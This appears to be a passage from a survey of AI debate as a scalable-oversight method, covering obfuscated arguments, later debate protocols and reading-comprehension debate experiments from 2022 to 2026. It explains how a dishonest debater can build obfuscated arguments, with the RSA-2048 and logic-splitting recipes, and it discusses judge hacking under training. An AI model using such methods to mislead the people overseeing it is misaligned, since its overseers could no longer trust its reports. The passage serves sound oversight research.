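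In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can handle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can take exponential time to check. People can't be copied for cross-examination as models easily can, so the team rewound the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent, which required some good faith. A later version used a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement.

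In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed several further problems and the rules they had adopted in response:

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| True claims that together suggest something false | A round may be about which answer the claims support |
| Disputes over whether a vague claim counts as true | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the next subject costs a small part of the debater's score |
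| Exaggerated certainty | A score that heavily penalizes confident errors |
| Claims that cannot all be true, when the opponent can't tell which is false | Debaters give each claim's probability assuming the earlier ones are true |

The scoring rule matters because counting wins would reward overconfidence. Suppose the honest debater assigns a probability of 98 percent to claims that turn out true 98 times in 100, and the dishonest one assigns them 99.99 percent. The dishonest debater would win on the 98 true claims and lose on the two false ones. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points in total over the honest one from the 98 wins, but falls behind by more than 10 on the two losses.

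The team also screened the judges it recruited online. Judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

### A flaw that neither side can find

None of these rules helped with a problem that Barnes first ran into while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where.

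Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem of obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here has 309 digits. Alice therefore makes two claims, that there is no factor in the lower half of the range up to the square root, and none in the upper half. She can do this without knowing where the factor is. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one claim is false, but he can't tell which. If he always could, he would find a factor in about 1,024 steps by repeatedly halving the range. Instead he has to guess which half to challenge, and Alice splits that half the same way. After one wrong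 guess, he is in a range with no factor, where everything Alice says is true. His chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸, so the judge will almost certainly end up checking a single number that doesn't divide RSA-2048 and rule for Alice.

The judge can't just side with whoever insists that there must be a flaw somewhere. Bob's own argument consists of the test result and a proof that the test is reliable, and Alice can say that some step of the proof must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which every step that anyone checks is right. For this question, Bob might persuade the judge that an error in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so Barnes and Christiano don't expect the example itself to cause trouble.

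They also give a recipe from formal logic that works for any false statement P. Alice picks an unrelated statement B that is as likely to be true as false. She claims that B implies P, and that "B implies P" implies P. Together these claims imply P. If P is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. Alice can split each claim again with a new statement. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, exactly one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

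The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim, argues that it implies the answer, and repeats the process. Eventually, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and found no way to tell them from honest ones. An honest argument could also be long and depend on every step. In one case they had filled in less than half of the honest argument and already had about 30 claims. On the claim where the two sides' probabilities differed most, one side gave nearly 100 percent and the other gave 96 percent, so the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure to favour the honest side.

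These examples show that a skilled person can write an obfuscated argument that doesn't look suspicious, but they don't show how often such an argument would win, or whether debaters who simply wanted to win would discover the method. The people who built the arguments knew what they were trying to demonstrate, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "not systematically".

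### The step that fails in the 2018 guarantee

In the 2018 theorem, if Alice's claim is false, some reply will expose her whatever she says. This is still true of an obfuscated argument, since some series of choices leads to the factor of RSA-2048. The theorem assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and so makes those choices, but a real Bob may be unable to find them. Alice only has to cut a range in half, while Bob has to solve a problem that may be intractable. The honest-advantage assumption therefore fails even if the judge never errs and Bob plays as well as any real debater could.

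Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can establish only answers in the class MA. An answer is in MA if it has a written proof of manageable length that a polynomial-time judge can check, possibly using random numbers. If the debaters have enough computing power to search an argument for flaws, they might as well write out the whole argument and have a model trained to imitate a person check each step.

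This is a serious loss, because experts often know things for reasons they can't put in this form. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may rightly distrust an approach because it tends to get messy, but have no step-by-step argument to give a layperson. Barnes and Christiano suspected that amplification has the same weakness. There, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a split of the question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. The overseer can't distinguish it from a good split without expanding the whole tree.

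The researchers thought that an argument could still be trustworthy if a random search would find a flaw in it, either because the argument is small or because its conclusion could be false only if it had many flaws. An example in the first write-up shows why the number of flaws matters. Suppose the debaters can count primes exactly only in ranges of a million numbers, and otherwise have good estimates. If Alice overstates the number of primes below a trillion by 1,000, she can spread the excess over 1,000 of the million ranges, so Bob has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an error in the range he reaches. If she overstates it by 100 million, nearly every range has to contain an error.

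### Writing the argument out in full

A reader of *Debate update* suggested having both debaters write out their complete arguments before the debate, so that each could quote from the other's. The reply was that this would work and was close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it would not extend debate beyond the complexity class MA.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) work out what debate can achieve within that limit. Their example is a model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage has to be right, but it would be too expensive to have an expert read a whole contract for each training example.

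In outline, Alice produces a complete record of her reasoning, Bob repeats the work and identifies a step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges that step. The record breaks the reasoning into steps small enough for Bob to check, so he doesn't have to guess which one is wrong. For a problem that takes T steps to solve, each honest debater needs time that grows only slightly faster than T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to human judgments that vary at random.

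This removes the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048. Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which would take more than 10³⁰⁷ lines, whereas Bob can write out the test in full. But debate can then no longer explore one branch of an argument that is too large to write down. In a dispute over a software change, the programmer would have to document every part of the code thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

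Well-known theorems show how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful system, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that those theorems fail when the work relies on a black box such as human judgment. Having two debaters compete avoids this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols that need only one system. According to Li and colleagues, such protocols work if errors in a small fraction of the judgments would not change the result, or if the judgments have a special algebraic structure.

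### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

The prover-estimator protocol of 2025 returns to splitting arguments into pieces, but Bob no longer has to say which piece is wrong. Suppose Alice divides the range of possible factors of RSA-2048 into 100 parts and claims that none contains the smallest factor. Bob replies that exactly one of these claims is false and gives each a 1 percent chance of being false. Alice now has to pick a part and say in which direction Bob's estimate is wrong. The part she picks almost certainly doesn't contain the factor, so his estimate is off by one percentage point and she earns very little. If she divides that part into another 100, the error shrinks to a hundredth of a point. Alice won the older game because nobody could find the factor, but in this one the same difficulty keeps her from gaining much.

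A second rule keeps Bob from calling every claim unlikely. Before each split, Alice bets on whether his current probability is too high or too low. Bob then estimates probabilities for the new subclaims, and these imply a probability for the claim they support. If Alice chose the right direction, she earns an amount proportional to the difference between the implied probability and his earlier one. For example, if Bob gives a true claim 20 percent but his estimates for the subclaims imply 70 percent, Alice earns an amount proportional to the 50-point gap. To avoid this, Bob has to underrate at least one subclaim too, and Alice pursues that one until it reaches the human judge. The stakes rise every round, so Bob loses more when he is caught than he gained earlier.

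This is also the reason for the stability condition. If a true conclusion depends on 100 steps that must all be right, Bob can say that exactly one is wrong and give each step a 1 percent chance of being the wrong one. His answer implies that the conclusion has a probability of zero, even though his estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point. He would answer an obfuscated argument the same way, so the protocol can't distinguish it from a fragile true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need stability to ensure that true arguments win, but not to ensure that false ones lose.

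They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and reserve debate for claims that rest on a large body of uncertain evidence. The honest physics arguments from 2020 could fail if just one of their many claims was wrong, so the protocol would probably have rejected them unless someone found a more robust version.

The theorem shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but it doesn't give a usable way to find him. The proof constructs his strategy by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Alice's incentive to be honest is also weak. With a stability value of 4 and five levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/4,096, while Bob can keep the payoff of an Alice who is always wrong near zero. Because Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, Brown-Cohen and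 colleagues recommend updating him several times in training for every update to her.

### A guarantee for every question

The protocol of Li and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee for the same stable problems. Bob can either object that an argument is too sensitive or pick a subclaim at random. To decide, he gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible and uses it to measure the argument's sensitivity. If he picks a subclaim, the probability of picking each one is proportional to its weight.

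In the earlier example of 66 supporting papers out of 99, 17 errors would overturn the majority, so each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is just under 4. In a proof with 100 essential steps, each step needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 100.

Bob can follow this procedure without knowing which subclaim is false or predicting what Alice will do. Honesty becomes a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect training to find dominant strategies more reliably than strategies that depend on what the opponent does, but their results are purely theoretical.

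The debate has to be repeated many times. If one debate exposes a false claim with a probability of 1 in 1,024, it takes about 4,700 debates to expose it with 99 percent probability. The paper's lower bound implies that no black-box method can succeed with far fewer.

These limits also stop the argument about RSA-2048. With a maximum sensitivity of 4 and five levels, an argument in which every piece is essential can split each claim into at most four pieces, which gives at most 1,024 pieces at the bottom. A person has to be able to judge each of those directly, so Alice can't fit 10³⁰⁸ possible factors into them. This is close to what Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020, that an argument is trustworthy only if it is small enough or robust enough for random checks to find a flaw. The later theory states that limit exactly and shows how bounded debaters can reach it, but it doesn't make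 it possible to verify arguments of almost any size, as originally hoped.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a dataset about passages often several thousand words long. The prover defended an answer by splitting it into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose one to pursue. Both players began as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger commercial models acted as the "oracle", the stand-in for a reliable human judge. The estimator learned from the oracle's verdicts after every batch of debates, and the prover trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

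Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 percent without improving. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters went no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator had access to the passage but put every probability near 50 percent.

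Guan and Hou's abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapse into uninformative play. The results support only the second description, because the prover hardly changed and so had not learned to exploit anything. Guan and Hou also argue that the failure is structural and not an artefact of scale, but their own account of the experiment suggests otherwise. In 100 iterations, the prover received at most 20 updates, each with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The oracle's feedback was noisy and only weakly related to correctness. Guan and Hou describe two comparison systems, one that answers directly and one that uses ordinary debate, but report no results for either. It is therefore unclear whether these models could have learned the task under any rules.

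The set-up was easier than the protocol in one respect, because the oracle labelled subclaims throughout the debate and the estimator trained on those labels, whereas the protocol consults the judge only at the end. The estimator still failed to improve. The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can answer its own subclaims and combine them into a stable argument, but these provers often couldn't write a relevant subclaim. Most likely, the models were too weak, and the training too short and noisy, for the protocol's incentives to have any effect. The experiment doesn't support the protocol, but it is also poor evidence against it.

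The play assumption remains a concern, since the incentives are small even in theory and better models might not learn from them either. Guan and Hou sensibly propose that future work first make the oracle reliable, then train the estimator alone on clean subclaims, and only then train the two players together.

These experiments did not measure obfuscation, because the debates were too shallow for it and none of the questions were deliberately built with hidden flaws. No published experiment yet seems to have trained models producing obfuscated arguments on purpose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the human debates as a sign that training may lead models towards obfuscation in some settings. This is plausible, since a debater can obfuscate without knowing where the flaw is, but models might also find easier ways to win.

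To demonstrate obfuscation, an experimenter would have to show that the model can't locate the flaw in its own false argument any better than its opponent can, and that such arguments become more common as training rewards winning. A long false argument that fools a judge would not be enough, because the model might know exactly where its error is, or might simply be confused. The first condition would be easy to check with questions about the factors of large numbers, because the experimenter can multiply two secret primes and know which claim is false, while neither debater can work it out.

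## Debates about a text the judge cannot read, 2022 to 2024

Researchers at New York University (NYU) looked for a task that would let them measure success rates, which were missing from OpenAI's physics debates. They had people debate a question about a long story, gave the judge little or no time to read the story, and compared the verdicts with a known answer.

### The QuALITY design

The questions come from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test that the NYU group built, largely from science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The group tried each question on readers with unlimited time and on readers with 45 seconds to search the story. Debate researchers favour questions that the untimed readers got right and most of the timed readers got wrong, since a quick search won't settle those. They keep two of the four answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

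In the form that became standard in 2023, two debaters read the story and defend one answer each, while the judge sees only what they write. Without further rules, a dishonest debater could invent a plot that supported the wrong answer. The debaters may therefore quote the story, and software marks the quotations that match the text word for word. As in the digit game, debaters choose which evidence the judge sees but cannot falsify it.

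*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to test the ability-gap assumption in the obvious way, with a weak judge. Claude 2 judged GPT-4's arguments on exam questions and did no better than it did alone. Khan, Hughes and colleagues suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments. A judge that can attempt the question itself can also ignore the debate. Models trained to be honest also often concede when told to defend a false answer to a factual question, whereas debaters can find quotations for either side in a long story.

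Hiding the text avoids these problems. It limits the judge's information but not its ability, so the judge can be a person or the best model available. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, thought that gaps in ability were closer to the problem developers will eventually face, but that gaps in information were more likely to give results with the models of the time.

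### Two null results

The earliest experiments did not hide the story completely from the judge. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers, who produced 2,944 arguments for right and wrong answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts the writer had highlighted in the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they argued for, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer.

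The 194 judges were online crowdworkers who earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right. They had 90 seconds to answer and could search the story in that time. Some saw only the story, some the story and the excerpts, and some the arguments as well. The excerpts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. On about half of the questions, judges were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with excerpts, and 71.7 percent with excerpts and arguments. The ranking was the same on the remaining questions, which had a different kind of wrong answer.

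Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Judges who said they used the arguments were no more accurate. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers never responded to each other.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), where writers attacked the existing arguments, again with excerpts. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had trapped its passengers. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The dishonest writer quoted the ship's worry about displeasing its masters and argued that bounty hunters typically make such demands. The honest writer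 answered that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is decisive but impossible to prove with a quotation.

This time the researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges could abstain. The first scoring rule made it worthwhile to answer when at least 60 percent sure, and a later one raised the threshold to 75 percent. These are the results after the counterarguments:

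| Threshold | What the judge saw besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| 60% | Excerpts and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| 75% | Excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| 75% | Excerpts and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

When the judges gave an answer, neither the arguments nor the scoring rule significantly affected their accuracy. Two raters gave a sample of the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10, so bad writing is not an obvious explanation.

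### Debates between people, 2023

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the judge no direct access to the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from NYU's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges between February and August 2023. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

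The judges competed on a leaderboard. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who was 90 percent sure of the right answer scored −0.15, one who was 90 percent sure of the wrong answer scored −3.32, and one who said 50 percent scored −1. In 91 percent of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45 and 55 percent, so the judges did start out not knowing the answer.

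| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy by a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy by GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with human debate than with human consultancy, a difference that is just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5 percent, because some questions were flawed. Human debate was also the only condition in which judges outscored someone who gave up immediately. With human consultants, the length penalty explains at most about 0.2 of the poor average score, and confident mistakes explain the rest.

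Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60 percent when a person did. GPT-4 debaters also used evidence badly. They quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters, and 35 percent of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations.

Michael and colleagues interpreted the contrast between people and GPT-4 as a sign that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and more skilled consultants make consultancy less accurate. The differences were in that direction, but neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from the human ones. The researchers also added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, so the participants and their experience varied across the four conditions, and statistical checks could only partly correct for this.

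The researchers read through the wrong verdicts, about 25 in each of the two human conditions, to find their causes. In 46 percent of the debate errors, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38 percent the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 33 percent the judge had stopped too early, after a single round or right after changing sides. In consultancy, the main cause, at 52 percent, was that the judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the project, Bowman (2023) found the overall accuracy both reassuring and worrying. After months of practice, judges still ruled confidently for the wrong answer on 6 or 7 percent of questions, and he saw no easy way to fix that.

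### Debates between language models, 2024

Khan and colleagues used stronger models and worked harder on the prompts. Their debaters argued for three rounds, writing at the same time, with at most 150 words each per round, while consultants could use 300. In the main results, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, argued before a judge that was either another copy of itself or a person.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Able to read the story |
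|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21, choosing them by their explanations and their agreement with one another, without using the answer key. In the test phase, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The 28-point gain over people without help is approximate because the figure for those people comes from a separate set of 24 questions. The gain over consultancy is more reliable and matches the 10 points that Michael and colleagues found.

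The model judge's 22-point gain over consultancy is less impressive than it looks, because this judge believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time, as one of the researchers behind the 2023 study pointed out in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Half of the consultants defended the wrong answer, so a judge who always believed them would score 50 percent. A score of 54 percent means the judge believed correct consultants only 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. Consultancy with such a judge tests little besides gullibility, so the results with human judges give a fairer comparison between debate and consultancy.

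The model judge also had to be strong for debate to help much. Valentine, one of the paper's authors, wrote afterwards that debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly as a judge and showed no clear effect with GPT-3.5. Even GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer arguments and sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, so the researchers limited the length of arguments and ran each debate in both orders. These sensible precautions removed known weaknesses that debaters would have tried to exploit during training, so the results support the judge assumption more than they would have without such protections.

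Human judges were wrong in 12 percent of debates and 22 percent of consultancies, for much the same reasons as in 2023. In 67 percent of the debate errors, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly, and in 26 percent it had not properly answered its opponent. In 74 percent of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to extract the decisive evidence. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy, which surprised the researchers. However, the judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. In debates where judges could not question the debaters, verdicts given with at least 75 percent confidence covered 65 percent of the questions under debate, and 94 percent of those verdicts were right.

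In the one small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the published code on 40 questions with GPT-4 Turbo in every role, for about $60. Accuracy was 40 percent without help, 82.5 percent with debate and 85 percent when the judge could read the story. Fleming gives 57.5 percent for consultancy, but the two halves of that result, 13 and 39 right out of 40, average 65 percent. Even with 40 questions, the gain from debate over no help is far too large to be chance. Fleming did not optimize the debaters, so the replication does not test the claim about persuasiveness in the original paper's title.

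### Picking the most persuasive of sixteen arguments

To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, or 32 in one case. A second model, usually GPT-4 Turbo, read each version without access to the story, alongside a stock reply from the opponent: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The debater then used the version that made this model most confident in the debater's answer. The method needs no answer key, so developers could also use it on questions whose answers nobody knows.

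Using four models and various amounts of selection, they created 20 debaters and ranked them in a tournament with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

GPT-4 Turbo choosing from 16 versions had a rating of 141 on a scale where an unoptimized Claude 2.1 is zero, so it should beat that model 69 percent of the time.

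Debaters did better when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating. Under consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. The trends for debate were similar with three different judges. This is some of the best evidence from language models for the honest-advantage assumption, although the arguments were short and any flaw in them concerned what the story says.

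The trend may not be general. A debater's rating depended more on which model it was than on how much selection was used, so part of the trend reflects the difference between weak and strong models. When Khan and colleagues used a model unlike the judge to make the selection, accuracy fell and the trend weakened. Human judges had very similar accuracy with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as debaters, although the two models' ratings were 139 points apart. Radhakrishnan used Claude 2 on the same dataset and found no strong relation between a debater's rating and judge accuracy. All these models had also received training that encourages honesty, which may make them worse at defending falsehoods.

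After publication, one reader said they had expected the researchers to train the debaters against the judge. The reader objected that selecting among samples is weak optimization, so the result would generalize less than the title implied. One reply called this method, best-of-N selection, a very good approximation of reinforcement learning. Valentine more cautiously called it a reasonable approximation of "moderate amounts" of such training and said that real training would apply far more optimization pressure.

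Valentine's version seems right, because choosing the best of 16 samples can make any type of argument at most 16 times as common. If a model tries a deceptive trick in one argument out of 10,000, selection can raise that to at most one in 625. Quantilizers have a similar limit. Reinforcement learning does not, because each round starts from what the previous round made more likely, so a trick that wins reliably can become the model's normal style.

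Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studied the question in 2026, considers success under best-of-N selection necessary but not sufficient for success in training. Its researchers found that choosing from only ten samples produced judge hacking in some settings, so the method can reveal problems. But because selection works on one question at a time, it cannot reveal a trick that fools the judge on every question, which training would probably find and spread. Valentine himself said he would not be surprised if human debaters who knew their judge was a language model found strange strategies that broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. The experiment therefore leaves the play assumption mostly untested, and later work that trained debaters on the same dataset bears on it more directly.

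### Why the early experiments found nothing

Nearly everything about the experiments changed at once between 2022 and 2024. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when debate replaced each baseline. For the two-turn experiment, accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.

| Experiment | Judge's time with the story | Baseline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Story and excerpts | −1.6 |
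| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 5 minutes | Story and excerpts | −2.6 or −2.0 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | Consultancy | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | None | No help | +28 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | None | Consultancy | +10 |
| Fleming, model judge | None | No help | +42.5 |

Extra turns are an unlikely explanation, at least for model judges. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and got the best accuracy after one or two. Radhakrishnan used a single turn in which the debaters never saw each other's arguments, and an untrained judge still scored 73.1 percent with the debate and 67.2 percent without it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found judges equally accurate after one turn and after two. There is less evidence about human judges. Some of the errors in the 2023 debates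 came from stopping after one round, but nobody has compared different numbers of rounds with human judges while keeping everything else the same.

Checked quotations matter a great deal, since the model judge became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed them and left only arguments. But they don't explain the change either. The writers in 2022 had marked their excerpts in the story itself, so those judges had genuine evidence too.

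Debater skill probably affects the size of the gain. Human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated, and the most common cause of error in both positive studies was an honest debater who used the evidence badly. But even GPT-4's clumsy debates in 2023 raised judges' accuracy from near 50 percent to 78 percent, so a positive result did not require great skill. The effect of incentives is harder to assess because no experiment varied them while hiding the story. The crowdworkers of 2022 had 90 seconds and a few cents at stake, while the later judges had training and much more time. In the two-turn study, selected judges had five minutes and the reward for caution varied, but the arguments still did not help.

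The change of baseline explains more than any of these. In 2022, the comparison group already had the best excerpts and some time with the story, so the experiments measured only the effect of adding arguments. The later comparison was with judges who had no help, so it measured the combined effect of arguments and evidence. Khan and colleagues also ran something close to the 2022 comparison, reported in an appendix, and got a similar result. Their model judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, because the arguments gave the dishonest side more ways to mislead. The null and positive results are therefore compatible.

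### Finding evidence or checking reasoning

One objection to the whole design is that these debates may succeed because two people who have read a book show the relevant pages to someone who hasn't, while the arguing contributes little. In a survey of Khan and colleagues' human judges, 81 percent said they relied mostly on the quotations. Bowman noted that if a debate about a story runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting all of it, and the judge can read the story and ignore the debate.

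The gain from the arguments also disappeared in the experiments where judges could read some of the text. This was partly because they had less room to improve, since judges with five minutes and the excerpts already got about 81 percent of the questions they answered right. But unhurried readers do much better than that, so the arguments could still have helped.

Having an opponent seems to improve the choice of evidence. Human consultants showed the judge 5.8 percent of the story on average and human debaters 3.5 percent, yet judges were right more often in the debates. A method that brings out the passage a dishonest expert would rather hide is useful in itself, for instance when an AI system reports on thousands of scientific papers that nobody has time to read.

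But the theory is about checking reasoning, not finding evidence. Anyone who reads a QuALITY story at leisure can answer the question, so the judge lacks only information, as in the digit game. This leaves the ability-gap assumption untested. Debate seems to have worked poorly when the answer required more than pointing to a passage. In 26 percent of the wrong debate verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined, quotations could not easily establish the correct answer, and in 14 percent the answer depended on large inferences beyond the text.

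Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters were stronger only in having more information. Valentine agreed with a critic that hidden-text debate is a narrow test. Once a clearly stronger generation of models existed, he wanted to see it debate before a GPT-4 judge with nothing hidden. If that didn't help on tasks where the new models were much better than GPT-4, he would count it against debate. Later experiments let the judge see the whole problem. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reports one of them, distinguishes between a judge who uses a critique as a chance to verify something and one who accepts it as testimony. A judge who cannot read the story can verify that a quotation is genuine, but has only the debaters' testimony about the rest.

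## Debates in which the judge sees the whole problem, 2024 to 2026

When the judge can see everything the debaters see, a debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They expected future AI systems to surpass people in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, so they wanted to study gaps in ability between judge and debaters as well as gaps created by hiding a text from the judge.

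### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine sets and turned each question into a choice between a right and a wrong answer. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read, as in the earlier experiments. In five others, which the researchers call closed tasks, the debaters and the judge saw only the question. These covered school mathematics, formal logic, college subjects, very difficult science and questions that play on common misconceptions. The ninth set used images that everyone could see.

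Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judge was the same model or one of three weaker ones: Gemini Pro 1.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. Debates ran for three rounds. Each consultant session also ran for several rounds of questions, and the researchers held two sessions per problem, one for each answer.

Debate gave higher judge accuracy than consultancy on all three types of task. The comparison with a judge who answered alone, without any help, was less favourable:

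| Judge | Debate against judge alone, article hidden | Debate against judge alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debaters as capable as itself. With the middle judges, debate gave a small benefit or none on the closed tasks. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11). On questions that came with an article, every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

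The researchers suspect that the judges lacked practice, because developers train models heavily on answering questions and hardly at all on judging debates. A model trained to judge debates might do better. When the researchers asked judges to reason step by step before the verdict, accuracy fell or stayed the same. They think the weaker judges followed their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

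Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Picking the most persuasive of four drafts made debaters win more often but did not make judges noticeably more accurate. Kenton and colleagues read both results as mildly bad signs for training.

They also repeated Khan and colleagues' test of persuasiveness, which had used stories hidden from the judge, this time with five debaters and all the tasks. Every debater did better when it argued for the truth. But on the closed tasks, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill, and judge accuracy varied little between debaters. The encouraging trend from 2024 may therefore hold mostly for tasks where the judge depends on the debaters for information.

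### What to compare debate with

Debate's lead over consultancy is weak evidence because the consultant again had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50 percent. Kenton and colleagues chose this setup to simulate the worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones and the model has no incentive to prefer the right ones. But they also say it probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Real models mostly try to give the right answer, and often succeed.

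In March 2024, Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it believes. In the version Kenton and colleagues tested, the consultant chose the right answer on 88 percent of the questions with a hidden article, 84 percent of the closed questions and 71 percent of the image questions. A judge who always believes the consultant would now score 84 percent on the closed questions instead of 50, without being any better at judging.

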